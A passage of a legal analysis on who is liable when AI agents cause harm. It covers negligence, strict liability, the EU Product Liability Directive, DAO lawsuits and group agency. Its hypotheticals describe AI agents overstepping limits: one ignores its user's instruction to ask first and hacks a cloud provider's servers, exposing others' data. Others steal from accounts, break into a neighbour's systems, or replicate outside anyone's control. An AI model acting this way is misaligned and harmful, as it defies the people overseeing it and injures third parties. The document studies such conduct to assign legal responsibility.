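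In IMDA's example, company Y sells an AI personal assistant that can operate a computer. In its terms, Y warns that the agent may act unexpectedly and makes users responsible for whatever the agent does. Alice keeps her personal and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent access to the document. She tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, and repeats this with every new task.

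Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, when Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks into Z's servers. The attack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

Z and its customers could sue in negligence, but Alice's contract with Y would not help them, because they are not parties to it. The table sets out the care each party might have owed and its best answer to a claim.

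| Party | What reasonable care might have required | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, block illegal acts and disclose known weaknesses | It could not foresee every use of a general model |
| Provider of the browser tool | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked properly and made only the clicks the agent chose |
| Company Y | Test the agent, give users ways to approve its actions and disclose the remaining risks | It may have done all of this |
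| Alice | Set sensible limits and perhaps watch the agent | She told it to ask first, and it didn't |
| Cloud provider Z | Take ordinary security measures | It met the industry standard |

Z is mainly a claimant, but if it was careless, it could recover less in damages and face claims from its own customers, who controlled only where they stored their files.

It is hard to establish a duty of care even against Y, which was well placed to restrain the agent. Singapore law requires a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, and Y had none with Z's other customers. If Y owed them a duty, it might owe one to the whole world. The argument for a duty is that companies that sell agents for use at scale expect the agents to deal with strangers, and customers already expect these companies to repair security flaws.

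The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". That seems right for a product sold to the general public, and it would be odd to require her to watch an agent overnight when she bought it to save time. The agent's written reasoning also helps her case, if a court trusts it, because it suggests a better instruction would have made no difference.

It is quite possible that everyone in this example took reasonable care. In that case Z and its customers bear their own losses.

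### Foreseeing a harm and foreseeing how it happens

Even a careless company may escape liability if the harm was unforeseeable. Negligence law considers foreseeability at more than one stage. A company owes a duty of care only if it could reasonably foresee a risk of harm to someone in the claimant's position. It is then liable only for types of harm that it could reasonably have foreseen, and lawyers call other types "too remote". It can be liable for a foreseeable type of harm even if it could not have foreseen how the harm would happen.

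Two older cases show the difference. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged a wharf. The ship's operator was not liable in negligence because, on the evidence, it could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that the oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that workers had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because burns are an obvious danger of paraffin lamps, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

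Much of what surprises people about AI agents is how they act. IMDA's example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer might never have imagined theft but could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money.

The distinction is hard to apply when a court can describe the same harm broadly or narrowly. If the type of harm in Alice's case is financial loss, Y could foresee that a booking agent might cause some. If it is loss from a break-in at another company, Y could argue that a personal assistant had taken steps far out of proportion to its task. That argument was stronger in May 2026 than it is now, after the Hugging Face intrusion and the alleged break-in at the Australian fitness class.

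The working group disagreed about liability when an agent causes a truly unexpected type of harm. One view was that nobody may be liable, and that legislators would have to decide whether the victim should bear the loss. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so those who build, deploy and use them have foreseen and accepted that risk. They added that autonomy can be a design choice, as when a company gives an agent a web browser. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, supports the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's related position that an agent is an instrument of its developer and user, however independently it operates. But a court that accepts this must still decide whether the developer or user was careless.

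### When two careful companies' agents interact

Suppose a food importer rents space in a cold store. One company's agent runs the refrigeration, and another's runs the building's battery. The refrigeration agent has learned to pause the cooling when the battery is low. The battery agent has learned to sell power to the grid when the building uses little. One evening the cooling pauses, consumption drops and the battery agent sells power. This keeps the battery low, so the cooling stays off, and by morning the food has spoiled. Both companies had tested their agents as thoroughly as a careful company would.

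The harm was foreseeable, because spoiled food is an obvious type of harm when refrigeration fails, and the loop between the agents is only the manner in which it happened. The importer still loses, because neither company fell short of reasonable care. Arguing that everyone knows agents are unpredictable helps the importer only if it changes what counts as reasonable care. The importer could argue that, because agents are unpredictable, a careful company would have fitted a simple thermostat that overrides them. If the court agrees, the refrigeration company was careless.

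The disagreement in the working group matters more if a company was careless and the harm is of a strange type. Suppose the refrigeration company should have fitted the thermostat, and its agent, searching for power, broke into a neighbouring office's control system and exposed its customers' records. A court that looks at the type of harm would probably find this too remote from a missing thermostat. If the court instead held that the company had foreseen unpredictability in general, the company would have to pay, but on that reasoning it is hard to think of any harm it would not have to pay for. IMDA notes that foreseeability is likely to remain a problem unless the argument is tied to a defined type of harm.

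### How strict liability would change the result

IMDA considers strict liability for a defined group, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. A victim could claim against any of them, and they would then divide the compensation among themselves, partly according to how much control each had. Because that could take years, the law might instead name one company to pay first and recover from the others later.

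In Alice's case, Z could claim from Y or the model developer by showing that the agent caused its loss. Alice would probably fall outside the liable group, since the working group preferred to treat her as a user, not a deployer. The browser tool's provider would be liable only if legislators included it, though if the provider was at fault, a company that had paid compensation might seek a contribution from it. Z's customers would gain the most, because they have no contract with Y and little chance of finding out what went wrong inside its agent.

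The food importer would also recover. The cooling would have resumed if either agent had not taken part in the loop, so each was a cause of the damage. The importer would not need to show that either company should have tested more.

Supporters in the working group thought strict liability would also encourage companies to sell agents with narrower functions and better safeguards. Singapore's product liability rules do not currently cover losses from AI, whereas the EU's revised directive will make producers strictly liable for defective software.

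### Reservoirs and animals

Common law imposes strict liability for some things that escape. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a landowner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the landowner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. The rule applies to a dangerous thing that someone brings onto land for an unusual purpose. Some members of IMDA's group thought the rule offered a useful comparison for an agent that departs from its instructions, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous.

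English courts have also limited the rule to foreseeable types of damage, so it would not solve the problem of strange harms. The rule fits groups of agents especially badly. The refrigeration and battery agents were each harmless on their own, so a court would have trouble finding that either company had kept a dangerous thing.

Animals may be a better comparison, because they act on their own and the law has long distinguished between kinds of animal. Krook suggests adapting the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. For other animals, liability usually depends on whether the keeper knew of that animal's dangerous characteristics. Krook sees that this second rule is hard to apply to agents, because if an agent misbehaves only rarely and at random, its user may have no way of knowing that it is dangerous.

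Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have proposed sorting AI systems the way medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. They ask how much risk a system poses and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it (Farrar 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | "Pomeranian": New York City's chatbot for business owners, which gave wrong legal advice | "Fox": an open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
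| **Higher risk** | "Pit bull": a system that decides which emergency patients need help first | "Wolf": agents that earn money and create more agents outside anyone's control |

The owner of a Pomeranian or a pit bull pays for the harm it does, but pit bulls need closer regulation. The law would largely tolerate foxes, unless someone released one maliciously or with extreme carelessness. Medieval England tried to exterminate its wolves. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that if a wolf bites you, "there's no one to sue".

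The scheme usefully separates how dangerous an agent is from whether it has an owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol (2026)*, which considers agents that outlive their owners, also notes that animal law assigns responsibility by an animal's legal category, not by what it can do. But categories can mislead, as when Farrar presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents were more like escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI owned them.

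Sorting agents one at a time also leaves out what they do together. The refrigeration and battery agents would both be classed as low-risk and owned. Animal law does have a rule for groups, though. In *Arneil v Paterson* (1931), a Scottish case, two dogs with different owners attacked a flock of sheep together. The House of Lords held each owner liable for the whole loss, under a statute that required no proof of fault. Legislators could write a similar rule for agents that applied even if the owners did not know each other. This would be a larger step than the rule for dogs, because each dog had plainly joined in an attack, while each agent in the cold store did something that looked sensible.

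### The case against strict liability

The most serious objection in IMDA's paper is that nobody could predict how much a company might have to pay. A reservoir can flood only a limited number of mines, but an agent's mistake can spread to systems and people its developer doesn't know about. Companies might therefore keep useful agents off the market or stay out of some markets entirely.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, an economic analysis of US tort law, Herbosch (2025) doubts that such a large change is necessary. He argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products, and that courts already deal with similar uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear how a treatment affected the patient's recovery. He prefers targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. But he finds that AI raises distinct problems mainly when a system is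 highly complex or much of its benefit goes to other people. Groups of agents from several companies are likely to be very complex, so his doubts about the need for a large change apply least to them.

Another objection is that people will take less care if someone else always pays. Alice, for example, might stop telling her agent to ask permission. A law could address this by keeping careless users liable for their share, or by reducing their damages when they are also the victims. Some members of IMDA's group also worried that strict liability would treat companies that invest in safeguards the same as those that don't. This second objection is less convincing, because a company whose agents cause fewer accidents will have fewer claims to pay.

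IMDA discusses several compromises. Strict liability could apply only to high-risk uses or only to products sold to consumers, or the law could cap the amount a company must pay. The law could also limit liability to losses within one or two "hops" of the agent. In Alice's case, Z would presumably be one hop away and the customers whose files leaked would be two. A distance limit would make a company's liability easier to insure, but it would exclude many harms that groups of agents cause, since a small error may pass through several companies' agents before it hurts anyone.

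## The EU's product liability law and agents that work together

The European Union will soon make companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI agents. This could help people harmed by groups of agents, because companies can be liable even if all of them took reasonable care. A victim will still have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm. The new rules are in the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), which replaces a 1985 directive.

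### When the new rules begin

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, following a correction to the original text, which said "after 9 December". The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original date. Products released earlier stay under the old law. But if an update, or an AI system's own continued learning, substantially changes what a product does and the risks it poses, the changed version counts as a new release. Some agents now on sale will probably come under the new rules this way.

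The directive works through national laws, which the 27 member states must have in force by 9 December. By late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

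Consumers in countries that are late in putting the directive into national law will find it harder to claim. They cannot normally rely on a directive directly against a company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. A claim there might begin with an argument about whether software is a product.

### An assistant that deletes the family photographs

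Suppose Lena, who lives in Germany, buys a household assistant from company X in January 2027. Her storage is full, so she asks it to remove duplicate photographs. The assistant, an orchestrating agent, searches an online directory and picks company Y's agent to find the duplicates and company Z's agent to delete them. Y's agent returns a list that includes both copies of every duplicated photograph. The assistant passes the list to Z's agent, which permanently deletes every photograph on it. Lena loses 6,000 photographs and has no backup.

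All three agents are products under the directive, which covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Its main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. US courts have left open whether software is a product.

Y might argue that its list is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But Lena's complaint would be about the software that produced the list, and the directive recognises that software can cause damage when it runs.

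### Whether each agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to learn after release. The manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe with a warning. Under the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

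The court must also consider the foreseeable effect "on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it. X designed its agent to work with other companies' agents, so unclear or wrong answers from them were foreseeable. An assistant that permanently deletes files without checking that one copy will survive is probably defective.

The same factor may count against Z, because an agent that takes instructions from other agents will sometimes receive a bad list. Z could answer that its agent did what X's agent asked. Lena would have a better case if Z's agent had no way to restore deleted files.

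Y's agent is the hardest to call defective, because its list was accurate. The directive's factor on other products covers what they do to Y's agent, but here the problem came from what Y's agent passed to them. A court could still consider what it passed on, since the directive's list of factors is not exhaustive. Lena might argue that an agent that sells its lists to other agents should label them clearly. However, a court has to find a defect in a particular product, and the directive has no separate category for a defective combination of sound products.

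### When a machine chooses the component

Suppose X's agent had been more careful and had asked Z's agent to confirm that one copy of each photograph would remain, and Z's agent had wrongly replied that it would. X's agent might then be safe and Z's defective. If Z is a one-person firm with no money, Lena needs to know whether X is liable for harm caused by Z's agent.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective component that was integrated into its product, or connected to it, within the manufacturer's control. A component can be any tangible or intangible item, or a related service, which is a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions. Z's agent may not be a related service, because X's agent could have hired a competitor instead, but it can still be a component because it is software. The definition does not require the connection to be lasting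 or chosen by a person.

The control requirement is more difficult. X must have made the connection itself, or authorised or consented to someone else making it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. X would say that it did no more than this, and that nobody at X had heard of Z.

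Lena could reply that X made the connection, because its product found Z's agent and connected to it. She could also point to an example in the directive's preamble, in which a company presents a smart television as including a video application. That company is liable for defects in the application even though the customer has to download it later from another company's website. X similarly sold an assistant whose advertised abilities depended on outside agents.

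Lena seems to have the better argument, though no court has considered it. Her argument would be weaker if she had picked Z's agent herself, or if Y's agent had hired it without involving X's agent. It would be stronger if X's agent could hire only from a list that X had approved. That could tempt X to put no limits on which agents its own can hire, but an assistant that gives strangers' software access to family files is more likely to be defective itself.

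The answer matters mainly when X's own agent is not defective. Leaving Y aside, the table shows who would be liable, assuming each defect helped cause the loss.

| Defective agent | Z's agent is a component within X's control | Z's agent is not |
|---|---|---|
| X's only | X | X |
| Z's only | X and Z | Z |
| Both | X and Z | X and Z |
| Neither | Nobody | Nobody |

The language model inside X's agent does not raise this difficulty, because X chose it in advance, which makes it an ordinary component. If the model is defective, its developer can be liable alongside X.

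### The US component parts doctrine

US courts approach the problem from the component maker's side. As usually stated, the component parts doctrine makes a supplier liable if its part is defective. If the part is sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. The doctrine limits liability this way because a company selling an ordinary valve cannot be expected to check every machine that might contain one.

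Srinivasan points out in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the doctrine assumes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance. When a developer's orchestrating agent puts together parts in real time that the developer never specified, a court would have to decide whether the developer is the "assembler" of a product.

In a US version of Lena's case, Y would have a strong defence, because its list was accurate and it had no part in designing X's assistant. X looks most like an assembler. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a case about asbestos on a warship, the Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer is not liable for another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. X's agent arranged the combination, which seems to meet the second condition if a court treats the agent's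 choices as X's. But Lena would still have to persuade a US court that software is a product, and perhaps that lost photographs are property.

### What Lena must prove

The directive requires Lena to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but it also helps her do so. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to compile it in a form she can understand. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that its product was defective. Reed Smith expects these disclosure rules to be a significant change in countries where litigants traditionally see little of each other's evidence.

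The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle that explodes, which is the preamble's example. An assistant that deletes the originals along with the duplicates it was told to remove looks similar, so this may be Lena's easiest route against X. Even without an obvious malfunction, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and Lena shows that they are likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this last presumption easier to obtain, according to Reed Smith. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

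These rules work less well with three defendants. Each presumption concerns a particular product, so if Y withholds its records, the court presumes a defect in Y's agent and not in X's. The duty to disclose also covers only a defendant's own evidence, and the directive leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law, so Lena has a reason to sue all three companies, if only to see their records. Even then, she may be able to show only that one of the three agents must have failed. If a court takes "likely" to mean more likely than not, that would not be enough to win against any of the companies.

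She may not know that Y and Z were involved. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, describes this "invisibility" of agents and how hard it is to trace responsibility as they delegate work to one another. The three-year period for bringing a claim helps a little, because it starts only when she knows, or should know, which company she can hold liable. Srinivasan adds that exchanges between agents often leave no record. A court must presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the law may not require logging for an assistant that tidies photographs.

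### Sharing liability and blaming others

If several companies are liable for Lena's loss, they are jointly and severally liable, and none of them can limit its liability to her by contract. If Z is outside the EU, she can also claim against its importer or EU representative. If she asks a distributor to identify either a responsible company based in the EU or the distributor's own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month, the distributor itself becomes liable.

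A company whose product is defective cannot reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The preamble's example is an outsider who exploits a security weakness. This rule would help people harmed by groups of agents, since X could not use Y's unclear list or Z's agent acting too quickly to reduce what it owes. X might argue that the rule covers only acts by legal persons, which agents are not, but then it could not point to anyone else's act as a contributing cause. A court can reduce Lena's award if she was careless, for example by not installing an update that would have prevented the loss.

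National law governs how X, Y and Z then share the cost. Companies often settle this in their supply contracts, and Reed Smith advises them to review those contracts now. X cannot negotiate with a supplier its agent has not yet chosen, but it could limit its agent to companies that accept standard terms.

X's most promising defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under X's control. Germany keeps this defence for software, but Finland's proposal excludes it. X would argue that no test could cover every possible pairing of agents. The defence is more plausible if the defect appears only when particular agents interact. If the defect is that X's agent deletes files without checking for a surviving copy, a simple test would reveal it.

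### The losses the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. A person can claim for a damaged laptop used both at home and at work, but not for property used only professionally. The rule for data is stricter, because any professional use of the data rules out a claim. If Lena were a photographer and the deleted files included pictures she had sold to clients, she could not claim for those pictures.

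Her award might also be small. X would owe the cost of recovering the files, and Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies. But the directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law, and German law generally awards nothing for the sentimental value of lost possessions.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, nor breaches of privacy or discrimination in themselves. This excludes much of the harm that agents seem most likely to do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It adds that JPMorgan, the US bank, makes the client bear its AI agent's losses. The investors in the flash crash and the customers of sellers whose programs keep prices high would have no claim under the directive. Hugging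 Face would also have no claim, because it is a company. OpenAI could also argue that it had never put its research model on the market.

The law also requires a defect. Suppose a family's freezer and home battery fell into the same loop that ruined the importer's food in the cold store. The family could probably recover the cost of its food, however carefully the manufacturers had tested their products, because people expect a freezer to stay cold. But suppose a thousand homes have agents that switch on the heating when electricity is cheap. They all respond to the same price at once, the local power network fails, and one resident's refrigerated medicine spoils. Each agent did what a buyer would want. The resident would have to persuade a court that people expect such an agent to allow for the agents in neighbouring homes, even though nobody chose to use these products together.

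### The AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the excluded losses. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for fault-based claims, which each country's own law still governs. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's behavior. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

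Companies could have used these rules, and so could people with purely financial losses if their national law compensates such losses. For example, if X's assistant had wiped an architecture firm's drawings, the firm would have no claim under the Product Liability Directive. The withdrawn proposal would have helped the firm only if X had been careless, such as by failing to test how its agent passes work to other agents. If the firm had shown this failure, the court might have presumed that it led the agent to forward the bad list. The firm would still have had to prove that forwarding the list caused the deletion, which may be the difficult part when three agents are involved.

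In its 2025 work programme, the Commission said it was dropping the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, some politicians want to return to the subject. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. In an October debate, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

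### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Kokalari's answer does not help Lena much, because the AI Act is mainly a safety law and gives victims no general right to compensation. The Act divides duties chiefly between providers, which develop AI systems and release them under their own names, and deployers, which use them for professional purposes. X, Y and Z are all providers, but Lena is neither a provider nor a deployer because she used the assistant privately.

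The act can help a claimant indirectly. If a provider breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the Product Liability Directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective. But most of the act's detailed duties, including automatic logging, apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A photo assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, and a 2026 amendment has postponed those duties.

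The division also leaves a gap when a business runs the agent. If a photo-storage company had used X's assistant on Lena's files, it would be a deployer under the AI Act but not usually a manufacturer under the directive, unless it had put its own brand on the assistant or substantially modified it. Lena could claim against X without proving fault, but to claim against the storage company she would have to bring a contract claim or prove carelessness. The withdrawn directive might have made carelessness easier to prove.

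The roles become harder to apply when several agents are involved. Srinivasan argues that when a running agent calls on another provider's tool, responsibility is spread among the model provider, the system provider, the deployer and the tool provider. The deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf. For high-risk systems, the AI Act generally requires a provider and its suppliers to have a written agreement specifying what information and technical help the suppliers will give. That is practical when engineers choose a supplier months before release, but much less so when an agent chooses one during a task.

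## Whether the group itself can be sued

If a victim cannot find a company that is sufficiently at fault and able to pay, they might try to sue the group of agents itself. US courts have already allowed claims against a similar kind of leaderless group, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). A DAO runs on code stored on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its token holders make decisions by voting. It usually has no directors or office.

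### The case against Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner built software on the Ethereum blockchain that let people bet, partly with borrowed money, on the relative prices of cryptocurrencies. They ran it through a company, bZeroX, from 2019. In August 2021 the company handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Token holders then decided by vote how to use the administrator keys, which could change the code, suspend trading or redirect customers' funds. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the handover to put the business beyond the reach of regulators.

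In September 2022 the CFTC sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading platform. The DAO had no address or officers to receive the court papers, so the CFTC sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its discussion forum, where a post about the lawsuit soon appeared. Two investment firms and two groups that support decentralised finance objected. They argued, among other things, that Ooki DAO was a technology and not an entity, so suing it was like suing the internet.

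In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022), Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. He reasoned that the CFTC was suing the token holders as a group, not the software, for how they had used the keys. He also ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens, and ruled on 20 December that the DAO had received proper notice.

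Orrick treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that can sue and be sued without having registered as a company. California law requires two or more persons who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. The group must also act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires courts to recognise it as a legal entity. The token holders were persons, and they had consented because anyone who did not want a say in running the DAO could have sold the tokens. Their common purpose was to govern the DAO, and even those who voted against a proposal were doing that. The purpose was lawful because a trading platform is legal if it follows the rules. On fairness, Orrick wrote that the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

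Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. An industry lawyer told Blockworks, in *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, that anyone who did would have revealed that they were a member and might have become personally liable. Because nobody defended the case, Orrick assumed that the CFTC's allegations were true and gave judgment on 8 June 2023. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), he imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He also prohibited further violations and ordered the DAO's website to be taken down. The order extended to outside companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name, according to a CFTC statement (2023).

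A default judgment is a weaker precedent than a judgment in a contested case. However, the objectors had argued at length that a DAO is not an association, so Orrick heard both sides of that question.

### Token holders as partners

The Ooki penalty was against the DAO itself. Two other California cases concern whether a DAO's members can owe money personally. In the first, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, nineteen victims of a hack sued the founders and several companies in the US District Court for the Southern District of California. The hack, in November 2021, cost users of the bZx software $55 million, according to The Block's *DAO token holders are plausibly liable, judge rules in bZx class action* (2023).

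On 27 March 2023 the court let the case continue. According to JD Supra, the judge found it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and its token holders were partners. Partners in a general partnership are jointly and severally liable for its debts, so someone with only a few tokens could in theory owe the whole $55 million. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* notes that the judge was especially critical of Kistner's comments about using a DAO to avoid regulators.

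The second case concerns Lido, a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency and uses it as collateral in Ethereum's system for verifying transactions. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued Lido DAO and four investment firms, alleging that the tokens were unregistered securities. A company called Dolphin argued in court that Lido was just software that ran without human management. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the complaint described "an entity run by people", which held votes, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees.

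Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they don't intend to form one. Chhabria found it plausible that three of the investment firms had done so:

- Paradigm bought 10% of the tokens and allegedly guided Lido's development;
- Andreessen Horowitz paid $70 million for tokens and announced that it would take part in governance; and
- Dragonfly voted its existing tokens in favour of selling itself more.

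He dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels alleged little more than that the firm had bought tokens. Paradigm had argued to Orrick that Ooki DAO was a technology, but it did not argue the same about Lido.

In both cases the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and neither case appears to have produced a final ruling on who the partners were. In January 2025 a law firm was still asking to help lead the Lido investors' side, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*. Some states let DAOs avoid this problem. Wyoming, for example, lets a DAO register as a limited liability company, whose members normally risk only what they put in.

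### Whether the owners of agents are partners

These cases are of limited help with AI agents. An agent is not a legal person, so the members of any association or partnership would have to be the agents' owners. OpenAI owned all the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and one company cannot form an association with itself. Hugging Face would not need to sue an association anyway, since it could sue OpenAI.

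If five companies had owned the agents, it would be hard to show that the companies had consented to join a group. A token holder chooses to join by buying tokens and can leave by selling them. A company whose agent joins a message board on its own has not chosen to join anything, and it can't leave a group it doesn't know about. People can become partners without intending to form a partnership, but they must still have meant to run a business together as co-owners. Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures even though it had bought tokens.

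A group that formed to hack into a company would also lack a lawful purpose. California courts have refused to treat street gangs as unincorporated associations for this reason. When a plaintiff is enforcing a federal right, a federal court can use the federal definition of an association, which does not require a lawful purpose. A victim who sued under the federal hacking statute might therefore not have to show that the group had a lawful purpose, but would still have to prove mutual consent.

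The partnership cases would be more useful if the agents ran a business. Suppose three firms' agents set up an online shop together, keep its money in a shared cryptocurrency account and send each firm a third of the profit every month. If the firms notice the payments and keep them, they start to look like co-owners. Chhabria noted that sharing profits is evidence of a partnership under California law, and that a partnership agreement can be implied. A customer with a claim against the shop could then argue that each firm was liable for the full amount.

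The result is less clear if none of the firms noticed. US contract law allows programs to make contracts without their owners' knowledge, so a customer might argue that the agents had agreed to a partnership on their owners' behalf. A court would probably hesitate to accept this, because a partner takes on unlimited liability for what the other partners do, which is much more than the price of an ordinary purchase.

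Orrick's order about the website may be easier to adapt than the penalty. If agents are using a public message board to coordinate an attack, a court could order the company that hosts the board to take it down, without first identifying the agents' owners. That might stop the attack, but it would not compensate anyone. Ooki DAO had a treasury that collected fees from its users, but most groups of agents will have nothing similar.

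### When a group counts as an agent

The judges in the DAO cases looked for the people behind a group. Some philosophers think a group can also be an agent itself, with beliefs and goals that are not simply those of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit set out this theory in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, and List's 2021 paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* applies it to AI.

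List's argument starts from how social scientists explain what organisations do. Economists treat a firm as trying to maximise profit, and scholars of international relations treat states as players with strategies. List argues that if we cannot make sense of an organisation's behaviour without describing it as having goals, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has them, similar to our reason for believing in electromagnetic fields.

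For List, any agent must meet three conditions:

- it has some representation of how things are, which plays the part of beliefs;
- it has goals, or some other representation of how it would like things to be; and
- it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with its beliefs.

A group can meet these conditions only through its members, since it acts only when some of them do. But List and Pettit hold that the group's beliefs can differ from its members' beliefs, and a vote among a few members shows how.

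### Three agents that each say no

Suppose three agents look after a shared archive. They must delete a folder if it is out of date, its owner has approved the deletion and a backup exists, and they must keep it otherwise. They judge the folder as follows:

| | Out of date? | Owner approved? | Backup exists? | So delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Agent 2** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
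| **Agent 3** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the deletion itself, they reject it three to none. If they vote on each condition and then apply the rule, every condition passes two to one and they delete the folder. Under the second method, the group approves an action that every member rejects. List explains that the problem extends beyond majority voting. In general, a group cannot keep its views consistent if it settles each question solely by what its members think about that question.

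Now suppose there was no backup, and the owner loses the folder. Agent 1 was right about everything but was outnumbered. According to their logs, all three agents would have kept the folder, so a claimant won't find one that decided to delete it.

The claimant should instead look at the people responsible for the arrangement. List thinks people can be responsible for what an AI system or an organisation does if they knowingly carried out the action, authorised it or designed the system. A developer that told the agents to vote condition by condition could be responsible on this view because it designed the system.

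But that developer may not have been careless. Suppose each agent is right about each condition 90% of the time, the agents' mistakes are independent, and the missing backup is the only unmet condition. A single agent would wrongly delete the folder in 8.1% of such cases (a 10% chance of being wrong about the backup, times an 81% chance of being right about the other two conditions). Three agents would do so in about 2.6% of cases if they voted condition by condition, and in about 1.9% if they voted directly on the deletion. The developer chose the worse of the two voting methods, but still made a wrongful deletion much less likely than with one agent.

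Some evidence suggests that pooling judgments works this well in practice. In an interview (Franklin and Rachman 2026, *Q&A*), List describes Nicholas Miller's study of multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland. A hypothetical student who always gave the class's most common answer did far better than the average real student. Agents that run on the same language model may gain less from pooling, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

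If the agents had invented the voting method themselves, no person would have designed it, so the claimant would have to argue that the owners were careless to let their agents delete files under whatever method the agents chose.

### Trading programs and the Hugging Face agents

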